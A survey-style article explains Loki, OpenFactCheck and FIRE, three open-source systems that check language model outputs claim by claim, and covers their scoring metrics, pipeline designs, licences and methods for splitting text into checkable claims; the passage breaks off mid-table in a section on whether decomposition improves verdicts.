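# Loki, OpenFactCheck and FIRE: open-source tools for checking the factuality of language model outputs

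## Checking a model's text claim by claim

Loki, OpenFactCheck and FIRE are open-source systems for checking whether a text is factually correct. They are mainly used on the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write fluent answers but sometimes get the facts wrong. All three work on atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each that a person or program can look up separately.

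Loki (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a complete checker with a web page where journalists or content moderators can paste a text. OpenFactCheck (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a framework for building checkers from interchangeable parts and measuring how well they work. FIRE (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) is a method for deciding whether a single claim is true.

### Why free text has no answer key

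*Factuality of Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), sorts test sets for language models by the form of the answer: a letter from A to D, a yes or no, a short phrase or list of names, or free text. A program can score letters, yes-or-no answers and short phrases by matching them against a key. It cannot score free text this way, because a request such as "Tell me about Marie Curie" has many good answers. Two accurate biographies may have hardly a sentence in common, and a false one may differ from an accurate one by a single year. Measures of overlap in wording or meaning do not help much. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Hallucination to Truth*, that a text can score high on them and still be wrong.

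Researchers can avoid the problem by asking only questions with short answers, but then they miss some of what goes wrong in long ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that biographies written by three chatbots became less accurate towards the end. They suggest that this happens because facts that come early, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in the training data, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

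A single verdict on the whole text also works poorly, because a long answer usually mixes true and false statements. A strict judge would fail nearly every long answer, giving a biography with one error the same verdict as one that is mostly invented. Sentences are still too large a unit. In the same study, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported information. Adding a "partly supported" label leaves each annotator to decide how much support is enough.

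### Factual precision

The usual solution is to split the text into atomic claims, look up each one, and report the share that the evidence supports. This share is the text's factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all checked claims

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics." A checker can split this into four claims:

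- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
- Marie Curie was born in 1867.
- Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.
- Both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in physics.

Any encyclopedia supports the first three claims. The last is false because the 1911 prize was in chemistry. The factual precision is therefore 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. To rate a model rather than a single text, researchers average this figure over many answers. Min and colleagues leave out prompts that the model declined to answer, so refusals don't lower its score.

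A factuality score can change considerably depending on which claims are counted. Annotators for *FActScore* could label a fact irrelevant to the prompt, and the published scores keep those facts in the denominator. PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, scored 71.5%. Based on the label counts, dropping the irrelevant facts would raise its score to about 85% and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%.

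The measure also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim has equal weight, and that the pieces of the source do not conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates these assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit the assumptions reasonably well. Equal weight is the hardest to accept in practice, because a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

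Short answers can also score high on factual precision, since a one-line biography with a single safe fact gets 100%. To address this, Jerry Wei and colleagues, who published the checker SAFE in 2024, added a measure of completeness. They choose a number K of supported facts that a full answer should contain, then divide the number of supported facts in the answer by K, capping the result at 1. The harmonic mean of this result and factual precision is called F1@K. *FactAlign* (2024), a study of training models to be more factual, uses K = 100. With that K, the Curie answer, which has three supported facts, falls from 0.75 to about 0.06. The right K depends on how long an answer the reader wants.

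People can do all of this by hand, but it takes time and money, which is why there is interest in automatic checkers. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography checked. For *Factcheck-Bench*, a set of model answers with human labels, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) estimated that checking a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half. Software they then built cut this to between 15 and 30 minutes.

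### Factuality, correctness and faithfulness

Factuality here means agreement with the world. It differs from answer correctness, which is whether the model answered the question. If someone asks when Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize and the model replies that she was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris, every claim is true, so a claim checker would score the reply 100% even though the question is unanswered. Wang and colleagues make this distinction in the OpenFactCheck paper, and for that reason prefer test questions that researchers designed to provoke factual errors over general question-answering tests.

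Faithfulness is agreement with a document that the user supplied, while factuality is agreement with world knowledge. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) draws this distinction. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary which says that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it. In a hypothetical example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model that reads it and answers "Paris" is factually correct but unfaithful to the document.

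"Hallucination" is commonly used for both failures, but authors disagree about what the word should cover. Bang and colleagues reserve it for output that conflicts with the user's input or with the model's training data. On their definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, though that answer has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024. The claim is still false, so the cause of the error makes no difference to claim checking.

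Checkers compare a claim only with the evidence they have found, so "unsupported" does not always mean "false". Min and colleagues acknowledge this and define their score relative to a chosen source. In one of their examples, PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, and the annotators marked the claim as unsupported because Wikipedia's article on Arbore did not mention it, although the article on *Românul* did. Changing the source can also change the verdicts. When *FactAlign* ran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google, the number of supported claims per answer correlated with SAFE's own at 0.93, but the number of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82.

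### Scoring the checker

Automatic checkers also make mistakes, so researchers test them on claims that people have already judged, using the human verdicts as gold labels. The scores are again called precision and recall, but here they describe the checker rather than the text.

For the true class, precision is the share of the checker's "true" verdicts that match the gold labels, and recall is the share of the claims with a gold label of "true" that the checker called true. For the false class, precision is the share of its "false" verdicts that match the gold labels, and recall is the share of the claims with a gold label of "false" that it called false. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either is low.

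The two classes can give very different pictures of the same checker. Here is an invented test with 200 claims, of which 180 are true:

| | Verdict "true" | Verdict "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label true | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Gold label false | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The checker scores very well on true claims, with precision of 0.93 (170 ÷ 182), recall of 0.94 (170 ÷ 180) and F1 of 0.94. On false claims, precision is only 0.44 (8 ÷ 18), recall is 0.40 (8 ÷ 20) and F1 is 0.42. The checker missed 12 of the 20 errors, and 10 of its 18 warnings were false alarms. Those 10 are a small share of the 180 true claims, so they barely lower the scores there, but they outnumber the 8 errors it caught.

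A dummy that labels every claim true without looking anything up has an accuracy of 90%, against 89% for the invented checker. Its F1 for true claims is also slightly better, at 0.95, but its F1 for false claims is zero. A dummy that labels every claim false has an F1 of 0.18 for false claims. The invented checker scores higher than both on false claims, so it does add something, but its accuracy doesn't show this. Rahman and colleagues warn more generally that such metrics can mislead when the labels are unbalanced.

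The imbalance in the example is realistic. The OpenFactCheck paper estimates that between 89% and 94% of the claims in long answers from GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models were true. The estimate is rough because it comes from an automatic checker, and the models date from 2023. On the human-labelled claims of Factcheck-Bench, a dummy that always answers "true" had an F1 of 0.88 for the true class, higher than any actual checker in the same comparison. For finding errors, the relevant figure is F1 on the false class, which the Loki, OpenFactCheck and FIRE papers all report.

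### Earlier checkers

FActScore, from May 2023, made the share of supported facts a standard measure. Besides the human scoring, Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model judge each fact. Its overall scores came within 2% of the human ones. A checker can estimate a model's overall score well and still misjudge many individual claims, if it wrongly accepts about as many as it wrongly rejects.

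Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023) followed in July with *FacTool*, which extracts the claims from a text, writes search queries, collects the results and judges each claim against them. Most earlier work had assumed that the claim or the evidence would be supplied. FacTool also checks code, arithmetic and literature references, using a Python interpreter and Google Scholar instead of web search.

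Factcheck-GPT and Factcheck-Bench came out together in November 2023. Wang, Gangi Reddy and their co-authors divided the work of checking and correcting an answer into eight steps and had people label the outcome of each, so that developers could see which steps a checker gets wrong. Their best F1 score on false claims was 0.63, with GPT-4 as the judge. The first version of the paper used both names, which makes them easy to mix up. In the conference version, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2024) call the checker Factcheck-GPT and the data Factcheck-Bench.

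SAFE appeared in March 2024. It splits a long answer into facts and searches Google for each, writing its queries one at a time so that later ones can build on earlier results. Xie and colleagues describe it as the system most similar to FIRE, but stress that SAFE runs a fixed number of searches before it gives a verdict, however easy the claim is.

### Who published the three systems

The Loki software predates the paper about it. The code repository of Libr-AI, the company that develops Loki, has a citation record for version 0.0.2 from April 2024. The paper followed on 2 October 2024, with authors from Libr-AI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, and two Australian universities, Monash and Melbourne. Li, Han and colleagues (2025) formally published it in January 2025 among the system demonstrations at COLING, a computational linguistics conference.

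The first OpenFactCheck paper came out in May 2024. Iqbal, Wang and colleagues (2024) then published a short description of the software at EMNLP in November, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published a longer account with experiments at the same COLING conference as Loki. FIRE was public by the end of 2024, and Xie, Xing and colleagues (2025) published it in the Findings of the NAACL conference in April 2025.

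Yuxia Wang and Preslav Nakov, both of MBZUAI, co-wrote the papers on all three systems and, before them, Factcheck-Bench. Jiahui Geng, Hasan Iqbal and Iryna Gurevych worked on both OpenFactCheck and FIRE, Minghan Wang on Loki and OpenFactCheck, and Rui Xing on Loki and FIRE. Overlapping teams therefore produced the three tools, one of the main datasets for testing them, and Factcheck-GPT, one of the systems they are compared with. Such overlap is common in a young field and is no reason to distrust the figures, but it means that agreement among the papers is not independent confirmation.

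## How the three tools are built

Most claim checkers do the same work in the same order. Wang and colleagues reduce the systems they studied to three steps, and a tool that rates whole texts needs a fourth:

- A claim processor takes a text and returns a list of atomic claims.
- A retriever takes a claim and returns a list of passages that may serve as evidence.
- A verifier takes the claim and the passages and returns a verdict, usually true or false.
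- A scorer takes all the verdicts and returns one figure for the text, such as its factual precision.

Loki carries out all of these steps, and it also filters out claims not worth checking and writes search queries. OpenFactCheck lets the user choose the claim processor, the retriever and the verifier separately. FIRE merges retrieval with verification and leaves the splitting and scoring to other software.

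### Loki

Loki has five components. The decomposer breaks the text into claims and records which part of the text each one came from, so that the interface can highlight it. The check-worthiness identifier removes vague statements and opinions. Li and colleagues say it should reject, for example, a claim that MBZUAI has a vast campus, because people differ on what counts as vast. The query generator writes three search queries for each remaining claim, and the evidence retriever sends them to Google through a paid service called Serper. The claim verifier then compares the results with the claim.

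Each of Loki's components is a separate Python class. All except the retriever call a language model, with a prompt that contains a short task description, a few worked examples and instructions to answer in JSON, a structured text format. The next component can then extract the claims or queries without parsing prose. Li and colleagues wrote ten test cases for each task and tuned the prompts on them. They also supply versions built on NLTK and spaCy, two older language-processing libraries, but found the language model versions generally more accurate and robust.

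Developers can replace any of these classes or use one by itself. A newsroom could, for example, replace the web search with a search of its own archive and keep the other four classes.

A checker spends much of its time waiting for replies from remote services. Loki shortens the wait with asyncio, a Python library that lets a program send more requests while earlier ones are still pending. If a text contains ten claims, Loki can search for evidence on all ten at once. Components that do not depend on each other's results can also run at the same time. According to Li and colleagues, a whole check takes as long as three model calls and one web query in the ideal case.

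Four components call a model, so at least two of them must run at the same time to reach that figure. These are probably the check-worthiness identifier and the query generator, since both need only the list of claims. Running them together would save a step of waiting, but it would take slightly more computation because the generator would write queries for some claims that the identifier then discards.

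Model providers limit how many requests a customer may send per minute, so long texts can take longer to check than they ideally would. Loki keeps a queue of recent requests to stay below a maximum that the user sets. It also retries calls that fail because of a network error.

Li and colleagues designed Loki's results page to leave the final judgement to a person. It opens with a credibility score for the whole text. The user can then look at each claim, the evidence for and against it, and finally the source, the relevant paragraphs and why Loki classifies them as support or contradiction. The open-source web app has one page for submitting a text and another for the results. The paper also shows a fuller interface with a history of checks and a feedback form.

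Programmers can use Loki without the web page. In the instructions Li and colleagues publish with the code, one method, `check_response`, runs the whole pipeline on a text. Loki also works from the command line, where it accepts speech, images and video as well as text.

### OpenFactCheck

OpenFactCheck has three modules that take different inputs. ResponseEval, called CustChecker in the longer of the two conference papers, checks a text and is the module that competes with Loki.

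LLMEval rates a language model. The user runs the model on a fixed set of 6,480 questions from seven existing datasets, uploads the answers as a table and receives a report by email. CheckerEval rates a fact-checker. The user downloads claims or documents that people have already labelled, runs the checker on them and uploads its verdicts with the time and money used. The module returns precision, recall and F1 for true and false claims. Users of either module can choose to appear on a public leaderboard.

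Wang and colleagues intend the modules to support each other. LLMEval uses an automatic checker to mark free-text answers, and a checker that does well in CheckerEval is a good candidate for this. An LLMEval score therefore depends partly on which checker is used.

ResponseEval defines an abstract class for each of its three steps: `claim_processor`, `retriever` and `verifier`. An abstract class specifies what a component must accept and return, and the developer decides how it works. One retriever may search the web while another ranks Wikipedia passages by the words they share with the claim, as long as both return a list of passages. Wang and colleagues call the components task solvers.

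The solvers described in the papers come from FacTool, Factcheck-GPT and RARR. RARR, a 2022 system, looks for evidence on a whole document and then revises the document. It does not split texts into claims, so a user who wants its retriever for single claims needs a claim processor from another system.

To build a checker, the user lists the solvers in a configuration file, in the order in which they should run. The papers describe a file in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. It also names the input and output of each solver. A run then goes as follows:

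1. The program opens a shared dictionary, a store of named entries that holds everything produced during the check. The code calls it `FactcheckerState`.
2. The claim processor reads the text and returns its list of claims under the output name in the configuration file, for example `claims`. It also returns a success flag, which reports whether it ran properly and produced what it should.
3. The retriever starts if the flag reports success and the retriever's input name is also `claims`. It adds its passages to the dictionary under a name of their own.
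4. The verifier picks up the claims and the passages in the same way and adds its verdicts.

The program issues a warning if a solver fails or the names do not match. The solvers exchange data only through these named entries, so users can combine solvers from different systems. A user can follow Factcheck-GPT's claim processor with RARR's retriever and FacTool's verifier, or start at the retriever if the claims are ready. Developers can add their own solvers as plug-ins, a design that Wang and colleagues took from Fairseq, a toolkit for training language-processing models.

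Matching names show only that the data has arrived in the right place. Wang and colleagues point out that FActScore's method of splitting can produce claims such as "He is a university professor and the CEO of a tech startup company." This is a valid entry in a list of claims, and the success flag would not catch a problem, but no retriever can do much with it because nothing in it identifies the man.

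CheckerEval would not identify the faulty component either, because it scores only the final verdicts. To find it, a user has to swap components one at a time and repeat the test, though the plug-in design makes swapping easy.

*UrduFactCheck* (Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses the plug-in mechanism for Urdu, a language with far less material on the web than English. OpenFactCheck's *UrduFactCheck* repository supplies a claim processor, a verifier and three retrievers as plug-ins. One retriever searches in Urdu. Another translates the query into English, searches, and translates the evidence back. The third combines both, starting in Urdu and adding translated evidence if it finds too little. To switch retrievers, the user changes one name in a three-item list and keeps the same claim processor and verifier. The repository's settings file is in JSON, not YAML.

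OpenFactCheck has a website where people who do not program can pick each component from a drop-down list and paste in a text. Programmers can install OpenFactCheck as a Python library. To use the default solvers, they need accounts with OpenAI for the language model and with SerpAPI and ScraperAPI for finding and reading web pages.

### FIRE

FIRE takes one finished claim and returns true or false. Xie and colleagues focus on verifying claims because earlier research found it the hardest part of checking a text. They describe FIRE as an agent, a program in which a language model chooses the next action.

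In Loki and ResponseEval, the search for evidence on a claim ends before the verifier gives its verdict. FIRE has no such division. It gives the model the claim together with all the evidence found so far, which at the start is none, and the model replies with either a verdict or a search query. Xie and colleagues write this as a function of the claim *c*, the evidence *E* and the model's parametric knowledge *k*, which is what the model knows from training:

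f(c, E, k) = a verdict, if the model is confident; a new search query, if it is not

A web search component runs the query and adds the returned snippets to *E*. The model then gets the claim again with all the evidence collected so far. After a set number of searches, a final verification component makes the model give a verdict on the claim using the evidence it has.

Unlike Loki, FIRE cannot send all its searches for a claim at once, because each query can depend on the results of the previous one. A program could still run FIRE on many claims in parallel.

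The language model is the easiest part of FIRE to replace, and Xie and colleagues tested nine models. FIRE has no web page for general users. Its repository holds four test sets in which each line contains a claim and its label. The sample entry is the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin.

### One passage in three systems

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It is 450 metres tall and beautiful." The year is right, but the tower is about 330 metres tall, and its beauty is a matter of taste. The steps below follow the published designs, though a real run might split or word the claims differently.

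Loki receives the whole passage. Its decomposer returns three claims:

- The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889.
- The Eiffel Tower is 450 metres tall.
- The Eiffel Tower is beautiful.

It links the first claim to the first sentence and the others to the second. The check-worthiness identifier drops the claim about beauty. The query generator writes six queries for the two remaining claims, perhaps including "Eiffel Tower height in metres", and the retriever collects the results. The verifier finds support for the year and evidence against the height. The user sees a score of 50%, if the score is the share of claims supported, and can open the claim about the height to read the sources that contradict it.

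ResponseEval also receives the whole passage, but its three standard steps do not include a check-worthiness filter, so whether the claim about beauty is checked depends on the user's choice of claim processor. If the processor leaves the claim out, the score is again 50%. If the processor keeps it, a verifier that can answer only true or false must label it true or false, which gives a score of 67% or 33%. The outline code by Wang and colleagues also includes a verifier that classifies each passage of evidence as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards the claim and can answer "not enough evidence".

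For the claim about height, a verifier that uses the prompt in the longer OpenFactCheck paper returns a record with four fields: its reasoning, the error, a corrected sentence and the value "false". OpenFactCheck also gives a verdict on the whole text. In the paper's example, a passage about the United Arab Emirates contains one true and one false claim, and the website shows a credibility of 50% and the overall judgement "False". The Eiffel Tower passage would presumably get the same judgement. Neither LLMEval nor CheckerEval can check the passage, because LLMEval accepts only answers to its own questions and CheckerEval accepts only verdicts on its own claims.

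FIRE needs another program or a person to split the passage into claims first. Given the claim about 1889, a good model would probably answer "true" from memory. For the claim about the height, it might answer "false" straight away, or search once, read that the tower is 330 metres tall and then answer. FIRE outputs a label for each claim but no score for the passage.

FIRE has to label every claim true or false, even an opinion such as "the Eiffel Tower is beautiful". Xie and colleagues found in their error analysis that a strict model may label debatable claims false, so FIRE relies on an earlier processing step to remove opinions. That step must also replace pronouns with the names they refer to, such as "it" with "the Eiffel Tower".

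### Could FIRE run inside the other two?

FIRE takes a claim and returns a verdict, so it could in principle replace the steps between those two points in Loki or OpenFactCheck. In OpenFactCheck, it could replace the verifier, which accepts a claim and a list of evidence, if the retriever passed on an empty list and FIRE did its own searching. FIRE does not fit the retriever class, which must return a list of passages.

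In Loki, FIRE would replace the query generator, the retriever and the verifier. The code would not be hard to write, but the two designs conflict. Loki is designed to show people evidence, and when FIRE answers from the model's memory there is no evidence to show. Xie and colleagues tested a setting that requires at least one search for every claim, which would suit Loki better but give up some of the savings FIRE was built to achieve.

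No published version of either combination has turned up. Both OpenFactCheck papers mention FIRE as a separate checker but do not list it as a supported system. The last recorded change to Loki's public code dates from October 2024, a month before the FIRE paper came out. FIRE's repository page does not mention Loki or OpenFactCheck.

Ahmad and colleagues write that UrduFactCheck builds on all three systems. Its components run in a fixed order, and its combined retriever looks for more evidence when it has too few results, regardless of the model's confidence. Other studies have used FIRE without the other two tools. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of how to check long research reports, includes it among several verifiers for comparison. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests a "FIRE-style" agent with a simpler loop that allows only one extra round of retrieval.

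### Licences, maintenance and models

| | Loki | OpenFactCheck | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help a person check a text | Build checkers; test checkers and language models | Verify one claim with few searches |
| Starting input | A text, or speech, an image or a video | A text, a model's answers or a checker's verdicts | One atomic claim |
| Replaceable parts | All five components | Claim processor, retriever, verifier | Mainly the language model |
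| Interface | Web app, command line, Python library | Website, Python library | Research code |
| Licence | MIT | AGPL-3.0 | None listed in April 2025 |
| Intended user | Journalists, content moderators | Developers, researchers, general users | Researchers, developers of checkers |

The MIT licence allows almost any use, including in closed commercial products. The AGPL requires people who run a modified version as an online service to offer its users the source code. Code without a licence remains under ordinary copyright, even if anyone can read it. Unless Xie and colleagues have added a licence since April 2025, FIRE is open-source only in the sense that its code is public, and a company should ask them before using it. The paper describes the method, so others can write their own version.

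Loki is the best known of the three projects and appears to be dormant. Good First Issue's project listing, *Libr-AI/OpenFactVerification*, shows 1,123 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and a last code change on 3 October 2024, the day after the paper appeared. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Loki among legacy and inactive projects. Loki's instructions link to an online service run by Libr-AI, and the company may have developed that service further without publishing the code.

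OpenFactCheck is still active, though its current repository has only 29 stars. Version 0.3.0, archived as *hasaniqbal777/OpenFactCheck* (2024), dates from August 2024, and Wang and colleagues had reached version 0.3.9 by that December. Releases then slowed, and in April 2025 the newest version of their Python package was about six months old. The project has since moved to a new repository, which they updated on 17 June 2026. It has automated tests and a ready-made setup for running the software in a container. The old repository is archived, so links to it in earlier papers lead to code that no longer changes.

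In April 2025, FIRE's repository had three commits (saved sets of changes) and no releases. This is common for code published with a research paper, but it means users have to fix whatever breaks when a search service or model provider changes its interface.

All three tools date from the GPT-4 era. Loki works with several model providers and with local models, though its instructions call for an OpenAI key for every task. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that only some models, such as GPT-4, reliably produced the JSON Loki needs. Xie and colleagues ran FIRE with four OpenAI models, three versions of Claude, and small open models from the LLaMA and Mistral families.

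Li and colleagues compare nine tools and mark OpenFactCheck as lacking support for other languages and for a choice of model providers. Neither was built in, but the plug-in design allows both. Ahmad and colleagues have since added Urdu, and Wang and colleagues describe setups in which small models verify claims without an outside service.

Anyone who installs one of these tools today will probably want to use a newer model. Switching models should require only a small code change, but the prompts may need retesting, since Li and colleagues tuned theirs on 2024 models. The published accuracy figures would not apply to the new model.

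## Splitting text into claims worth checking

To turn a text into a list of claims worth checking, a checker has to split it into separate claims (decomposition), rewrite them so that they make sense without the surrounding text (decontextualisation), and filter out opinions and vague remarks (check-worthiness). FIRE leaves all three steps to other software, though the DeepFact study added a claim extractor to FIRE.

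Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later. If the decomposer misses a claim, the verifier never checks it, and if the decomposer changes a claim's meaning, the verifier checks a statement that is not in the text.

### Loki's rules for claims

The prompt for Loki's decomposer, as Li and colleagues give it, contains four main rules:

- Each claim represents one fact.
- It has fewer than 15 words.
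- It makes sense by itself, with complete names in place of words such as "she", "it" or "the company".
- Every sentence in the text yields at least one claim.

The worked example in the prompt is a sentence about Mary, a five-year-old girl who likes playing the piano and doesn't like cookies. The example answer splits this into three claims, each beginning with "Mary".

Loki's limit on claim length can conflict with the need for context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) discusses a sentence in which John Smith supports government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" has five words and no pronouns. But a search might show that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and a checker could then call the claim false. The paper's fuller version names the podcast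 and its subject, but at 16 words it is too long for Loki.

The rule of one fact per claim is also open to interpretation. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that there is no clear point at which to stop splitting. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but also the claims that at least one state has a ban and that California exists. Their quality criteria therefore don't cover how finely a text is split.

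*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) proposes a compromise between small claims and complete ones. One of its examples gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. Without the date, the figure may be wrong for another year. If all the details stay in one claim, a wrong date makes it false. TriQua stores the population as a core fact, attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers, and verifies them together. It then scores them as three units, so if only the date is wrong, the score is 2/3 instead of 0.

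On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average, depending on the model that ran it. When Liu and colleagues scored each core fact and its qualifiers as a single claim, the difference rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points. The comparison may favour TriQua somewhat, because the human scores also count small facts separately.

### Pronouns and missing context

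The OpenFactCheck paper describes three ways of extracting claims from text. The second sentence of the Eiffel Tower passage, "It is 450 metres tall and beautiful", shows how they differ.

FActScore divides a text into paragraphs and then sentences, and has a language model split each sentence into claims. It leaves pronouns as they are, so one claim would be "It is 450 metres tall". This matters less in biographies, because "he" or "she" usually refers to the person named in the prompt.

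FacTool extracts claims directly from the whole document, so the model has the context to replace a pronoun with the name it refers to, such as "it" with "the Eiffel Tower". However, the model may miss some facts when it processes a long document in one pass.

Factcheck-GPT uses the document to rewrite both sentences and claims so that each can be understood on its own. It would turn the sentence into "The Eiffel Tower is 450 metres tall and beautiful", split it, and make sure both claims name the tower. This is the most thorough of the three methods, but it takes more processing.

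Replacing pronouns may not supply all the context a claim needs, as the John Smith example shows. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether missing context changes the verdict. A language model writes a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, and they then search for evidence on both versions and verify each one. The claim "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" can pass without naming the court, because only one court fits the description.

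They applied the test to claims from four extraction methods: SAFE, VeriScore, DnD and their own, Claimify. VeriScore extracts only claims that seem verifiable, and DnD splits text into claims and decontextualises them in one prompt. With Google as the search engine, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13% of each method's claims. Some of these changes may reflect different search results for the two versions.

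For another 8% to 10% of the claims, both versions had support, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a man called Miller, described in a text as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the claim is only that Miller is an architect, a search may find a Miller who designs buildings. The verdict would be right, but the evidence would be about another man. This would be a particular problem in Loki, where users read the evidence to decide for themselves.

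### Opinions and other uncheckable sentences

Loki requires every sentence to yield a claim, even though some sentences contain only opinions, which it later filters out. The two steps can work together if the decomposer collects everything and the filter discards what is not worth checking. Collecting too many claims is safer than collecting too few, because the filter cannot restore a missing claim.

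The rule makes Loki depend heavily on the filter. It also requires the model to write a claim even for a sentence such as "I hope this helps!", and that claim may look factual, for example "The author hopes the answer is helpful."

The filter may have a lot to remove. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people label 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. Only 63% of the sentences in their final sample contained a factual claim.

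Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of Loki's verdicts, its speed and its cost, but not the accuracy of its filter. The closest published figures are for Factcheck-GPT, which sorts whole sentences into factual claims, opinions, non-claims and others. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, it kept 96% of the factual sentences but also 43.5% of the rest. About a fifth of the sentences it kept had nothing to check. SAFE, whose instructions do not cover sentences with nothing to check, extracted claims from 93.5% of them.

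Factcheck-Bench is less useful for testing a filter. Wang and colleagues found that 661 of its 678 claims were factual, so a filter that let every claim through would be right 97.5% of the time.

People also disagree about what is checkable. Agreement among Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. Many earlier studies defined check-worthy claims more narrowly, requiring that they also interest the public or be potentially harmful. Loki's filter has no such condition, so it would keep a claim about the year the Eiffel Tower opened.

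How a checker treats a single opinion can change a text's score considerably. The table below shows the factual precision of the Eiffel Tower passage as written and with the correct height. The year is right in every case.

| Treatment of "beautiful" | Height given as 450 metres | Height given as 330 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1/2 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Kept as a separate claim and marked unsupported | 1/3 = 33% | 2/3 = 67% |
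| Merged with the height in one claim | 1/2 = 50% | 50% or 100% |

Because the height in the passage is wrong, dropping the opinion and merging it with the height give the same score. If the height were correct, the scores could differ. The merged claim "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall and beautiful" passes if the verifier ignores "beautiful" and fails if it requires evidence of beauty. A reader who sees the failed claim might think the height is wrong.

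Trivial claims, by contrast, can inflate the score. If the decomposer added "The Eiffel Tower is a tower" to the claims from the passage as written and dropped the opinion, the score would rise from 50% to 67%, although the text would be no more accurate.

### How well models split text

The main accuracy comparisons of Loki, OpenFactCheck and FIRE use ready-made claims, so they do not test how well text is split into claims worth checking. Li and colleagues bypassed claim extraction so that every system would judge the same claims, and Wang and colleagues did the same. FIRE has no extraction step.

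This is a fair way to compare verifiers, since each gold label belongs to a particular claim. But the scores do not measure how often Loki would miss a claim, distort one or treat an opinion as a checkable claim when a user pastes in an article. Wang and colleagues plan to add tests of the intermediate steps to OpenFactCheck.

For Factcheck-Bench, Wang and colleagues examined the splitting itself by comparing ChatGPT's claims with those of human annotators for 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced the same number of claims as the annotators for 211 sentences, more for 48 and fewer for 18. Where the numbers matched, the wording was also very similar, with a word overlap of 0.88.

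Claimify is a more elaborate method. It takes a question and an answer and processes the answer one sentence at a time:

1. A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the parts that are not.
2. The model looks for ambiguity, such as an unclear "they" or "next year". If the context does not settle the meaning, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear.
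3. The model splits the remaining sentence into claims and puts any context it has added in square brackets.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods on 396 Copilot answers, using GPT-4o throughout. The source text supported 99% of the claims from both Claimify and VeriScore, 97% from SAFE and 89% from DnD.

The methods differed more in what they left out. Metropolitansky and Larson broke each sentence into small pieces of information and checked which of them appeared in the claims. Claimify covered 88% of the verifiable pieces and VeriScore only 56%. SAFE and DnD covered 87% and 92%, but they also included most of the unverifiable pieces. Metropolitansky and Larson did not compare final verdicts with human ones, so their results do not show that Claimify would make a checker more accurate.

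*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* also relies on a language model for much of its scoring. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, manually checked how 120 randomly chosen passages had been split and found problems in 11 (9%). In five cases the meaning had shifted slightly, and in two a pronoun or similar reference remained unresolved. None of the claims were invented. Correcting the 11 splits by hand changed their scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120 passages. Splitting errors may have little effect on an average score, but they can still matter to someone reading about a particular claim.

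### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Splitting a text into claims shows where its errors are, but does not necessarily make the verdict on the whole text more accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested this in *Decomposition Dilemmas* by running the same verifiers with and without splitting. They used splitting prompts from VeriScore, FActScore and Wice, and combined each verifier's scores for the separate claims into one verdict on the text.

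The table shows some of their results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts. Guessing gives 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to compare a claim with evidence.

| Text | Verifier | Not split | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
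| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
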